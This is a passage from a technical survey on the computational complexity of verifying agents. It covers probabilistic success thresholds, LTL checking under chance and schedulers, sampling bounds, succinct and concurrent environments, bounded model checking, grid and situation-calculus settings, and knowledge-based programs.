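l = ½ + ½h

s = ¾h

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives h = ¼ + ⅝h, so h = 2/3. It follows that l = 5/6 and s = 1/2.

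The same method works for any chain. We first assign the value 1 to states from which success is certain and 0 to those from which it is impossible. Finding these states requires only the graph, not the exact probabilities. Every other state gets an equation like those above. Without the first step, a state that leads only back to itself would give the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove that the remaining equations have exactly one solution. Gaussian elimination finds it with about n³ arithmetic operations for n states.

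Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether the probability of success exceeds a threshold is complete for PL on explicit graphs. A problem is in PL if some coin-flipping program with logarithmic memory accepts with probability above one half exactly when the answer is "yes". PL contains NL and lies inside P, so the probabilistic question is only slightly harder than the question about every run.

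If the number of steps is limited, we can calculate the probability of success step by step without solving equations. In an example from Littman and colleagues, an agent builds a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works with probability 1/2, and the castle stands with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. An agent that digs twice and then builds has a moat with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. An agent that digs up to three times, but stops as soon as it has a moat, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs 1.75 times on average instead of 2.

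### Counting runs

If the agent is a program in a history-dependent environment, the equations don't help, because we would need one for every history, but we can count runs instead. With n fair bits, every complete run has probability 1/2ⁿ, so an agent succeeds with probability at least p exactly when it succeeds on at least p × 2ⁿ runs. With 40 bits and p = 0.99, it can fail on nearly 11 billion runs and still meet the threshold. One failing run no longer proves that the agent falls short, and the obvious proof would be a list of about 11 billion failures.

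The class for such questions is PP, short for "probabilistic polynomial time". A problem is in PP if there is a polynomial-time program that reads the input and a string of coin flips, and accepts on more than half of the possible strings exactly when the answer is "yes". Because the majority can be as small as a single string, PP is much larger than the class of problems that practical randomised algorithms solve.

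The standard PP-complete problem, MAJSAT, is to decide whether most assignments to a formula's variables make it true. To reduce it to verification, we can reuse the agent that reads n bits and accepts exactly when a hidden formula ψ is true. Its success probability is the fraction of assignments that satisfy ψ, so it exceeds 1/2 exactly when most assignments do. Liberatore's proof in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) uses nearly the same environment, where each action gives one more variable a random value. Littman and colleagues need only one action, which draws all the values at once and evaluates the formula.

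For the upper bound, suppose every probability in the environment is a multiple of 1/D. We can treat a next state with probability j/D as j equally likely branches. If we extend shorter runs with idle steps, there are D^b branches in total, and the problem is to decide whether the number that succeed is at least some threshold K. Littman and colleagues move this threshold to half of all branches by adding dummy branches that always accept or always reject. Replaying one branch takes polynomial time, so the problem is in PP.

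A similar construction shows that the problem is just as hard when the required probability of success is fixed at 99 per cent. Suppose the environment starts with a random move that leads straight to the goal with probability 0.98 and to the hidden-formula test with probability 0.02. If a fraction q of the assignments satisfy the formula, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02q. This is at least 0.99 exactly when q is at least 1/2, and deciding whether q is at least 1/2 is also PP-complete.

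| Required success probability | Checking a given agent |
|---|---|
| above 0 | NP-complete |
| at least 0.99 | PP-complete |
| 1 | co-NP-complete |

PP contains both NP and co-NP. It contains NP because, for any formula ψ and new variable z, the formula "z or ψ" is true for more than half of all assignments exactly when ψ is satisfiable. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for PP could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy would therefore collapse if a PP-complete problem belonged to any of its levels. So checking a 99 per cent success rate is probably harder than the Π₂-complete problem of checking that recovery remains possible after every fault.

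Nobody has proved that PP differs from P. The recent proof that VP differs from VNP shows that small circuits that only add and multiply cannot compute the permanent, a polynomial that counts, among other things, the ways to assign n people to n jobs they can do. But ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so a fast counting algorithm remains possible in principle.

PP-complete problems may also be easier in practice than this suggests. Littman and colleagues cite early experiments in which random instances of PP problems behaved much like random instances of NP problems, and suggest that similar heuristics might work for both. This is weak evidence about verification, because the formulas that describe a real agent are not random.

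### LTL with chance and with a scheduler

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis determined how hard it is to check an LTL formula when the environment involves chance. They used explicit graphs with infinite runs and required the formula to be true with probability 1.

| Who makes the environment's choices | Checking an LTL formula |
|---|---|
| an adversary | PSPACE-complete |
| chance | PSPACE-complete |
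| both | 2EXPTIME-complete |

When the system's behaviour depends only on chance, verification takes time linear in the size of the graph and exponential in the length of the formula. Earlier methods took triply exponential time. Computing the exact probability takes time polynomial in the size of the graph and exponential in the length of the formula.

Their algorithm removes the formula's temporal operators one by one, starting from the innermost. In the parcel example, suppose the formula contains "F office". From the hall this is true with probability 2/3, so the algorithm splits the hall into two states, one for runs that will reach the office and one for runs that will not. It does the same with the lift and the stairs, then adjusts the probabilities. Among runs that start in the hall and reach the office, the next state is the lift with probability ½ × ⅚ ÷ ⅔ = 5/8 and the stairs with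 probability 3/8. Each new state records whether "F office" is true, so a simple label can replace it in the formula.

Each removal at most doubles the graph, so removing k temporal operators multiplies its size by at most 2ᵏ. Once none are left, the answer is the sum of the probabilities of the starting states that satisfy the remaining formula. To test whether the probability is 1, the algorithm needs only the edges, so the result would be the same if the lift worked one time in a thousand instead of one in two.

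Systems with both chance and a scheduler are much harder to check than systems with only one of them. The algorithm takes time quadratic in the size of the graph but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The usual automaton for LTL guesses what will happen later in the run. With a scheduler alone, this works because the scheduler can make the guess come true. But the scheduler cannot control coin flips, so when there is also chance, the guess may be wrong. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore build a larger automaton that eventually stops guessing, which adds another exponential. LTL synthesis is doubly exponential for a similar reason.

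Every algorithm for this problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In the proof, the scheduler has to write out the computation of an alternating program that uses exponential memory, one memory cell at a time, while coin flips determine the choices at the universal points. A short formula can't compare all 2ⁿ cells with their contents one step later, so coin flips pick one cell, the scheduler has to repeat its contents, and the formula checks only that answer. A scheduler that falsifies the computation will often pass a single check. But the formula requires the computation to start again infinitely often, so a scheduler that has to falsify it each time fails a check with probability 1.

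### Designing for a success rate

The design problem is to decide whether some agent succeeds with probability at least p. In a bounded environment, we can solve it by adapting the recursive search for a winning agent. After each run, the search averages over the environment's responses and takes the best action to compute the highest success probability an agent can still achieve. It stores one run and a few fractions of polynomial length, so the problem is in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because p = 1 gives the original design problem. Design therefore remains PSPACE-complete, although chance makes checking harder.

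The same search applies to checking a fixed agent that faces both coin flips and a scheduler. The agent's guaranteed success probability is its probability of success against the worst possible scheduler. Checking this probability for an achievement property is PSPACE-complete.

If we limit the length of an agent's description, we can guess an agent and check it. For succinct environments with short runs, this version of the problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing in polynomial time with an oracle that answers PP questions. A typical question in the class is whether we can fix some of a formula's variables so that most assignments to the others make it true. Littman and colleagues prove completeness for agents that follow a short plan, and Liberatore proves it for agents described by any short circuit, including one that reads the history.

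The limit on length can exclude the best agents. In an example from Liberatore, the agent sees a random formula with n variables and either takes a sure reward of 2 or gambles on a random assignment. The gamble pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the assignment makes the formula true and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is nearly 3 if exactly one assignment works and 1 if none does, so the best agent gambles exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If a polynomial-size circuit could always make this choice, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

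Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best agent on an explicit graph is P-complete. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state. Littman and colleagues show that finding a sufficiently good agent becomes NP-complete if its plan must be smaller than the graph, because the agent may have to take the same action in states that call for different ones.

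### What sampling can establish

We can also estimate a success probability by simulating runs and counting the successes. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of averages, gives the number of independent runs needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, this is about 18,400 runs. The number doesn't depend on how large the environment is or how complicated the agent's program is. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 1.84 million.

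If no run fails, a sharper bound applies. An agent that fails with probability 0.1 per cent completes 3,000 runs without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time. After 3,000 successes we can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that the method gives a false bound at most 5 per cent of the time. This requires the test runs to be independent and to have the same probabilities as runs in actual use.

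Sampling works well when the true probability is clearly above or below the threshold, but PP-complete problems include cases without such a margin. A hidden formula with 40 variables may be true for exactly half of its assignments or for one more than half. Telling these cases apart by sampling would take on the order of 2⁸⁰ runs, although there are only 2⁴⁰ different runs to check.

Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Suppose an agent in the bit-revealing environment with 40 bits fails on exactly one sequence. Each sampled run finds the failure with probability 1/2⁴⁰, so a million runs find it with probability about one in a million. A 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about 3 × 2⁴⁰ runs, three times as many as an exhaustive check, because random sampling repeats some runs. Neither method is feasible with 100 bits.

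If the bits are random, a failure rate of one in a trillion may not matter, and requiring every run to succeed may be stricter than necessary. But if someone who knows the failing sequence can choose the bits, they can make the agent fail every time. The sampled success rate is accurate only for random bits. With a scheduler, we have to choose its behaviour before we can sample, and the estimate holds only for that behaviour.

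One sampled failure disproves the claim that every run succeeds, but sampling can prove the claim only if the samples cover every run.

Methods that use the agent's program can do better on rare failures. A satisfiability solver searches for a failing run directly, so the search isn't necessarily slow when failures are rare. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that answers to NP questions are also enough to estimate the number of failing runs. One way is to add random conditions, such as "bits 3, 8 and 21 contain an even number of 1s", each of which excludes about half of the remaining runs. If some failing runs satisfy about k such conditions but none satisfy many more, there are roughly 2ᵏ failing runs. This estimate can be wrong by a constant factor, so it doesn't settle close cases, but it can distinguish one failure in a trillion runs from a thousand failures in a trillion.

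## How the environment is described and how long runs may be

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so the complexity of verifying an agent's behaviour depends on how the environment is described. A list of states and a set of rules can describe the same environment, but the verification problem can fall in a different complexity class for each description.

One example environment is a row of 20 lamps, all off at the start, with a single action, "press". Each press changes the first lamp. It changes any other lamp only when all the lamps before it are on, so the lamps show the number of presses in binary. Twenty on/off variables and 20 one-line rules describe this environment completely. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, so an explicit description needs about a million lines. If the bad state is the one with every lamp on, an agent that keeps pressing reaches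 it after 1,048,575 presses.

A computer can follow this run in well under a second from either description. That time is linear in the length of the list and exponential in the number of variables. With 100 lamps, the rules still fit on two pages, but the run takes about 10³⁰ presses and the list would be too long to write out. Hardness results for succinct descriptions apply to families of environments that include ones like this.

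### From listed states to variables

Suppose the next state depends only on the current state and action, runs have no length limit, and the agent always picks the same action. Checking a maintenance property is then NL-complete if the description lists every state, because it amounts to searching for a path to a bad state. If the description instead consists of n on/off variables with a rule for each, the same problem is PSPACE-complete.

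The upper bound again comes from guessing a route, with a count of the steps. A state takes n bits, and the count takes about as many, because a shortest route never visits a state twice and so has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. By Savitch's theorem, polynomial memory is enough even without guessing.

For the lower bound, we turn an arbitrary program with polynomial memory into an environment. Write the program as a Turing machine, which has a tape of memory cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a control state that determines what it does next. Each cell holds 0 or 1. The environment has the following variables:

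- for each cell, whether it holds 1
- for each cell, whether the head is there
- for each control state, whether the machine is in it

A machine with 100 cells and 10 control states needs 210 variables. The only action is "step", and each variable has a short rule. For example, cell 7 holds 1 after a step if it already held 1 and the head was elsewhere, or if the head was at cell 7 and the instruction writes 1. The head is at cell 7 after a step if it was at cell 6 and the instruction moves it right, or if it was at cell 8 and the instruction moves it left. The start state encodes the machine's input, and a state is bad if the machine has accepted. The agent avoids bad states exactly when the machine never accepts, and deciding this is PSPACE-complete.

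This environment is deterministic, so the agent has only one run. In a bounded deterministic environment, we could simulate the run in polynomial time, but here the run can last exponentially many steps before anything goes wrong.

Galperin and Wigderson (1983), in *Succinct representations of graphs*, found that such jumps are normal. They studied graphs whose descriptions are exponentially shorter than a list of nodes, and found no non-trivial graph problem that remained solvable in polynomial time. According to *Complexity of problems on graphs represented as OBDDs* (1999), Papadimitriou and Yannakakis then showed that complexity generally rises by an exponential. For example, deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all joined to each other goes from NP-complete to NEXPTIME-complete.

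The rise is smaller for some properties of agents. In the table, runs have no length limit and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

| Problem | Explicit description | Succinct description |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a maintenance property | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Checking a CTL formula | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Checking an LTL or CTL* formula | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
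| Checking a μ-calculus formula | in both NP and co-NP | EXPTIME-complete |
| Designing an agent that reaches a goal | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Describing the environment with variables doesn't change the complexity class of checking long LTL formulas, because the usual algorithm never stores the whole graph. Each pair of environment state and automaton state still takes only polynomial memory.

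Compressing the graph raises the complexity of CTL checking only to PSPACE, although a P-complete problem normally becomes EXPTIME-complete, as the design problem does. This is because the proof that CTL checking is P-hard needs a formula about as long as the circuit is deep, and compressing the graph doesn't shorten the formula. For any fixed CTL formula, checking a listed graph is in NL. The μ-calculus, a language that contains CTL*, can define a set of states by a repeated calculation, such as "start with the goal states and keep adding states from which the next step can be forced into the set". One short formula of this kind works for graphs of every size, so μ-calculus checking does rise to EXPTIME.

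### Programs that run side by side

Engineers often produce a succinct description unintentionally, by describing each part of a system separately. A description of ten components with ten states each lists only 100 states, but the whole system can be in 10¹⁰ states. Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, determined how hard it is to check such systems. In their model, each component is a small program with its own states and list of actions. When an action occurs, every component that lists it makes a move, and the others stay as they are. The agent we want to check can be one component, with the others as its environment.

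Their properties are CTL formulas with an added operator Kᵢ, which means "agent i knows that". Agent i knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state of the system in which agent i's own state is the same as it is now. Suppose a robot may enter a room only when it knows that the door is open. If the door can close without changing the robot's own state, a robot that saw that the door was open a moment ago doesn't know that it is still open.

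Lomuscio and Raimondi prove that checking these formulas is PSPACE-complete, the same as for CTL alone. Hardness follows from the CTL result. For the upper bound, they give a procedure for each operator, and the procedures call one another to check subformulas. To test whether φ can stay true forever, one procedure guesses a path one state at a time and checks φ at each state, storing only the current state and a counter. Once the path is longer than the number of states, some state must have repeated, so the path contains a loop that the system can follow forever. To test whether agent i knows φ, another procedure searches for a reachable state that agrees with the current one on component i and makes φ false. Each procedure needs polynomial memory, and the calls nest no deeper than the formula.

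The complexity depends on how knowledge is defined, and here an agent knows only what follows from its current state. Lomuscio and Raimondi contrast this with earlier results by van der Meyden and Shilov on agents that remember everything they have observed. When these agents move in step, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time of checking LTL formulas with knowledge operators. If formulas can also express common knowledge (everybody knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on), the problem is undecidable.

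The PSPACE result applies to two tools for checking systems of agents. MCMAS takes a description of each agent's states and actions, a protocol listing the actions it may take in each state, and a rule for how its state changes. Verics takes a network of automata that synchronise on shared actions. Lomuscio and Raimondi translate both input languages into concurrent programs and back with little change in length, so the verification problem is PSPACE-complete for both. A short version of the paper, Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006), has "P-complete" for MCMAS. This must be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's theorem unless P equals PSPACE.

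As described, neither MCMAS nor Verics keeps to polynomial memory. MCMAS stores sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which are graphs that test the variables in a fixed order and merge identical parts. The set of states in which an even number of 20 lamps are on has 524,288 members, but its diagram needs only 39 test nodes. For some other sets, the diagram is exponentially large whatever the order of the variables. Verics translates the problem into propositional formulas, which can also take exponential time. This is a reasonable trade-off, because the polynomial-memory algorithm saves space by repeatedly recomputing the same facts and would be impractically slow even on systems that the tools handle well.

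### Exponentially long runs

When the run-length limit b adds its full value to the input size, failing runs are short relative to the input, so checking achievement and maintenance properties stays in co-NP even if variables describe the states. For example, a limit of 1,000 presses in the lamp environment adds 1,000 to the input size, and simulating 1,000 presses is easy.

Stewart argues that such bounds suit achievement tasks better than maintenance tasks, since an agent should usually avoid bad states for as long as it runs, and therefore suggests allowing runs of up to 2ᵇ actions, which may be long enough in practice. Writing the bound in ordinary digits has a similar effect.

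With runs of this length, the single-action problem is co-NEXPTIME-complete if the environment has at least three states. As with short runs, a failing run proves that the agent is faulty, but it may be exponentially long, so replaying it can take exponential time.

Stewart's hardness proof uses the same three-state construction as for short runs, but with a larger bound on run length. The encoded program now runs for exponential time and may use exponential memory, which three states can't hold. But the next-state rule can recompute the memory's contents at every step by replaying the program along the recorded run, so the history serves as an exponentially long tape.

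With two states and one action, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether the agent has at least one successful run is NEXPTIME-complete with three states and one action. If the agent can choose between actions, design is NEXPTIME-complete with two states and EXPSPACE-complete with three or more. Stewart adds that bounds such as 2 to the power 2ᵇ give analogous results.

These problems are provably intractable, whereas the short-run versions are known to be hard only under unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. In the co-NEXPTIME-complete case, some faulty agents also have no polynomial-length proof of their fault that we could check in polynomial time. If every faulty agent had one, the problem would be in co-NP, and co-NP would equal co-NEXPTIME, which the hierarchy theorems rule out.

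The jump depends on the environment's access to its history. Suppose the next state depends only on the current values of n variables, and the agent sees only those values. Two runs that end with the same values then have the same possible futures. If a failing run passes through the same values twice, we can cut out everything in between, so the shortest failing run has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. We can search for it while storing only one state and a step counter, so polynomial memory is enough.

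The next table gives the complexity of checking a maintenance property. The first column covers the case where there is only one action, and the second covers the case where the agent's program reads only the current variables.

| Limit on the length of runs | Rule reads the whole run | Rule reads only the current variables |
|---|---|---|
| b | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| 2ᵇ | co-NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
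| none | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

In the second column, removing the limit on run length makes no further difference, because any possible failure can occur within 2ⁿ steps.

### Runs without a bound

The earlier proof that verification is undecidable without a bound used an environment with a single action, say "wait". The environment's rule simulates a program M for as many steps as the run has actions, and moves to a bad state once M has halted. Checking whether the agent avoids the bad state amounts to solving the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops.

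For a particular M, a proof may show that the agent is safe even though no simulation could. Suppose M searches for positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and halts if it finds them. By Fermat's last theorem, M never halts, so the agent is safe, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

The environment in this proof is deterministic and uses only the length of its history. We can also move the simulation into the agent. Suppose the environment has a second action, "quit", that leads to the bad state, and its rule ignores the past. An agent that reads the whole run can simulate M for m steps before each move, wait while M is still running, and quit once M has halted. So limiting the environment's memory does not make verification decidable if the agent's memory can grow without limit.

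### Bounded model checking

If we have an environment described by variables and want to know whether anything can go wrong in the first k steps, we can put the whole question into one Boolean formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Each sᵢ is a separate copy of the environment's variables, describing its state after i steps. Start is true of the start state, Bad is true of bad states, and Step(s, s′) is true if the agent's action in s can lead to s′. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the agent can enter a bad state within k steps. If the environment is history-dependent, the part for each step must take all earlier copies as input, so the formula grows faster with k.

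This technique is called bounded model checking. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) presents it as a complement to methods based on decision diagrams, which can grow large enough to exhaust a computer's memory. It uses a satisfiability solver to search, and after its introduction in 1999 it found many errors in systems that were too complex for competing techniques. Biere and Kröning (2018) recall that Kautz and Selman had already used the idea in AI planning, where they translated planning problems into satisfiability and outperformed the best planning algorithms by orders of magnitude. In a deterministic environment the two uses are nearly identical, since a planner looks for a run that reaches a goal and a checker looks for one that reaches a bad state.

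If the solver finds no satisfying values and the formula describes the agent and environment correctly, no run of the agent enters a bad state within k steps. In a bounded environment with k = b, this completely answers the verification problem. Otherwise, a run could still enter a bad state after step k, which is why *A survey of recent advances in SAT-based formal verification* (Prasad, Biere and Gupta, 2005) classes bounded model checking as an incomplete method.

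The lamps are a bad case. For 1,000 presses, the formula has 20 × 1,001 = 20,020 variables and is unsatisfiable. It gains variables but stays unsatisfiable as k increases to 1,048,574. The first formula that is satisfiable, showing that the failure can occur, has about 21 million variables.

For a complete answer, we need a number of steps after which no new failure can appear. For a maintenance property, it is enough to reach the most distant reachable state. With n variables, this distance is at most 2ⁿ − 1, but that bound is seldom useful, and finding the smallest sufficient number is at least as hard as verification. A solver can help find a larger number that is still sufficient by testing whether any run of k steps has no repeated states. If none does, every reachable state is fewer than k steps away. The number found this way can be far larger than necessary. For example, if the environment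 can move from any state to any other in one step, one step is enough to find every failure, yet some runs visit all 2ⁿ states without repeating one.

### Grids of every size

Each question so far has been about one environment, but a robot's designer may want to know that the robot works in every building with a certain layout, whatever the dimensions. Each building is finite, but there are infinitely many of them. *Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments* (Aminof, Murano and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem for agents that move on grids with rectangular obstacles. Its motivating example is a walk from Grand Central Station to Carnegie Hall with a rough map that shows only the landmarks' relative positions.

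On a single grid, an agent with finitely many internal states is easy to check, since it has finitely many combinations of position and internal state. Checking the agent over all grids is undecidable if it can move exactly one square at a time and can tell when it is at the edge. This is true even for one agent on an empty grid, when the property to check is that it never enters a given internal state.

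The proof uses programs with two counters, which can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether it is zero. The halting problem is undecidable for these programs too. The agent stores the counters in its position. If they contain 3 and 5, it stands three squares from the western edge and five from the southern edge. To add one to the first counter, it steps east, and to test whether that counter is zero, it checks whether it is at the western edge. If the grid is too small, the agent abandons the simulation. If the program halts, its counters never exceed some maximum value, so on a big enough grid the agent completes the simulation and enters its "halt" state. The agent therefore avoids that state on all grids exactly when the program never halts.

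Taking away the agent's ability to measure distances doesn't make verification easier if the number of obstacles is unlimited. Suppose the agent is in a city of regular blocks and can only walk to the next corner of an obstacle. It can then count blocks instead of squares, and the same proof works even if the blocks and streets vary in width.

Aminof and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable, and is in PSPACE, if the number of obstacles is fixed and agents give only relative commands, such as "go east until you are past this wall". The obstacles' sizes and positions may vary. Relative commands leave the exact stopping point open, so the check has to cover every possible one. The result allows several agents, each of which may have a fixed number of beacons that it can drop to mark a place and find again later. In one example, a security guard has to walk along every wall. A single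 beacon is enough for this, and the size of the agent grows only linearly with the number of obstacles.

In the proof, a single formula describes all runs on all permitted grids. It is written in an extension of LTL that can compare whole numbers. Such a formula can require the agent's x-coordinate to be larger at the next point, but not larger by exactly one. Deciding whether these formulas are satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. The agents are correct if no run that satisfies the formula violates the task.

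Verification is PSPACE-hard even for one agent on a grid without obstacles that is a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each position is a list of D zeros and ones, so there are 2ᴰ positions. The agent moves freely, and its coordinates serve as the truth values of D statements. Because it changes only one coordinate per move, it has a second internal state to mark steps that don't count. With a suitable task, the agent succeeds exactly when a given LTL formula is true on every infinite sequence of truth values. The difficulty comes from the task, not the grid, and it remains in two or three dimensions if the agent presents the truth values one at a time.

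The ban on exact distances is a limitation for robots that measure how far they have travelled. Aminof and colleagues note that the undecidability proof can be adapted to a positioning system with a small error, such as GPS. They leave open whether the proof also works for a robot that has no such system and can measure its own steps only approximately.

### Infinitely many objects

Limiting how many facts can be true at once can also keep verification decidable. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) does this for the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. The bound, b, limits the number of facts of each kind, not the length of runs, which may be infinite.

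One example is a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock, each with room for one item. A robot moves the items, new ones arrive at the dock and others leave from there. Over time, infinitely many different items may pass through, so the environment has infinitely many states. But each state contains at most k + 1 facts of the form "item x is at place l".

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for such theories. They use a version of the μ-calculus that can refer to objects and can express, for example, that any item on a shelf can always be returned to the dock. The proof replaces the infinite environment with a finite one. The rules never depend on which item is which, so situations that differ only in the items' names allow the same continuations. With one shelf and the dock, there are four arrangements up to renaming: both empty, only the dock full,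 only the shelf full, and both full. The finite version needs names to follow individual items from one situation to the next, but it can reuse the name of an item that has left. The number of names it needs is at most twice the number of objects that can be involved at one time, plus the number that a single action can mention.

The problem is EXPTIME-complete in b if there is a fixed limit on how many objects one fact can relate and the rest of the description is not too large. The hardness proof again encodes a machine's tape in the environment, this time as facts such as "cell 3 contains 1". The machine alternates between "there exists" and "for all", which the μ-calculus can express, so the result is EXPTIME rather than PSPACE, as it is for μ-calculus formulas on concurrent programs.

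A property may follow an object only while it still appears in some fact. Without this restriction, a formula could require a run on which n + 1 different items appear one after another. The warehouse has such a run for every n, but a finite version with only n names does not, so no single finite version would give the right answer for all properties.

Not every theory is bounded, but we can force a bound by blocking any action that would exceed it. In De Giacomo and colleagues' example, a phone cannot take another photo when its memory is full. Blocking actions changes the environment, so a property verified for the blocked version may fail in the original. An agent may also get stuck if no available action removes any facts. Checking whether the original theory already stays within the bound is safer. If the initial situation is within the bound, an algorithm can decide whether every later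 situation is too.

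## How the agent is described

An agent's description is part of the input, so it affects the complexity of verification just as the environment's description does. A designer can express the same behaviour as a table, a list of actions, a program, or instructions that refer to what the agent knows. A shorter description is easier to store and leaves fewer candidates to search through, but it can be much harder to check.

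### Tables, lists and controllers

A reactive agent is given as a table with one action for each state. If the environment is history-independent and described explicitly, we can delete every transition for actions the agent doesn't take and search the remaining graph. Checking a maintenance property is then NL-complete, as it is for explicit graphs in general.

We can check three other simple kinds of agent in the same way, on a larger graph. One of them, a finite-state controller, has q memory states and a table that gives an action and a new memory state for each pair of memory state and environment state. Laurence and colleagues give the sizes of the other descriptions. The last column is for an environment with 20 states and 4 actions.

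| Agent | Entries in the description | One node of the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | \|E\| | a state | 20 |
| k-reactive | up to \|E × A\|ᵏ | the last k states and the actions between them | up to 512,000 for k = 3 |
| Fixed list of m actions | m | a state and a position in the list | 80 for m = 80 |
| Controller with q memory states | q × \|E\| | a state and a memory state | 100 for q = 5 |

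Checking is NL-complete in all four cases, measured against the length of the whole input. For a 3-reactive agent, that input may include a table with half a million entries, so checking is easy only relative to the size of the table.

This method fails if the agent is an arbitrary polynomial-time program, whose next action may depend on the whole run so far. Verification is then co-NP-complete for bounded runs and undecidable for unbounded ones.

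In bounded history-dependent environments, checking is co-NP-complete for all five kinds of agent. It is in co-NP because we can still replay a failing run quickly. It is co-NP-hard even with a single action, when the only possible agent is a table with the same entry on every line.

### Compressed plans

*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) considers short programs that represent a single long sequence of actions. Some print the actions in order, while others return the i-th action when given i. In a bounded environment, the choice between them makes little difference to the checker, because it can first write out the whole list of at most b actions.

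If the sequence can be exponentially long, compression can make checking much harder. Suppose a plan-printing program simulates another program that uses polynomial memory. It prints "wait" at each step of the simulation and "quit" if the simulated program accepts. Suppose also that waiting changes nothing and quitting leads to the bad state. The plan is then safe exactly when the simulated program never accepts. Deciding whether the plan is safe is PSPACE-complete, even though the environment is deterministic and has only two states.

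A designer can also shorten a plan by leaving the order of some actions open. Ten actions in no fixed order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) covers such plans for succinct environments that involve chance. Deciding whether a fully ordered plan is likely enough to succeed is PP-complete. Deciding whether a partially ordered plan is likely enough to succeed in every permitted order is complete for co-NP^PP, because it requires the PP condition to hold for all of those orders.

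### Programs that branch on what the agent knows

Many agents can't see the whole state and have to work out what it might be. A knowledge-based program specifies what such an agent should do depending on what it knows. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* (Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player clears a board without clicking on a mine. The program has one line for each cell: "if you know that there is no mine here, click". The player repeats these lines until the board is clear. The program is easy to read but can be hard to follow, because deciding whether a cell is safe is co-NP-complete.

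Lang and Zanuttini (2012), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, determined how hard such programs are to check. In their model, a state gives values to n true/false variables, and the agent keeps track of the set of states it considers possible, called its knowledge state. The agent knows a formula φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every state in this set. There are two kinds of action:

- An action that changes the world gives no feedback. The new knowledge state contains every state that the action could produce from a state in the old one.
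- A test changes nothing in the world. The agent removes every state that does not fit the result.

A program combines actions using sequencing, "if … then … else" and "while … do". Its conditions are built from statements of the form Kφ using "and", "or" and "not".

In one example, two switches, x₁ and x₂, are hidden from the agent, which has to end up knowing the position of both. The program first tests whether the positions are equal. If the agent then knows that they are equal, the program tests whether both are on. Otherwise, the program flips x₁ before doing the same test. All four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, are possible at the start, so there are four runs.

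| Equal? | Next action | States possible before the last test | Both on? | State the agent knows at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | none | 00, 11 | yes | 11 |
| yes | none | 00, 11 | no | 00 |
| no | flip x₁ | 00, 11 | yes | 11 |
| no | flip x₁ | 00, 11 | no | 00 |

The agent reaches its goal on every run, so the program is a valid plan.

We can unfold any knowledge-based program that always stops into an ordinary policy, which branches only on the feedback it has just received. In a follow-up paper, Lang and Zanuttini (2013) illustrate this with a machine that has three components. For each component in turn, the knowledge-based program tests it if the agent doesn't know whether it works, and repairs it if the agent knows it is broken. Suppose the agent knows at the start that component 1 works exactly when 2 and 3 both do, and that 2 and 3 don't both work. Component 1 must then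 be broken, so the unfolded policy repairs it and then tests component 2. If 2 works, 3 must be broken, and the policy repairs it without a test. If 2 is broken, the policy repairs it, tests 3, and repairs 3 if necessary. The unfolded policy needs no reasoning while it runs, but it is correct only for this initial knowledge, while the original program works for any initial knowledge.

### Why they can be exponentially shorter

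An ordinary policy with n variables and |π| instructions can be in at most |π| × 2ⁿ configurations, each consisting of the variables' values and a position in the policy. If it returned to an earlier configuration, it could loop forever, so a policy that is guaranteed to terminate does so within |π| × 2ⁿ steps. A knowledge-based program can have far more configurations, because each includes a knowledge state, which can be any of the 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty sets of states.

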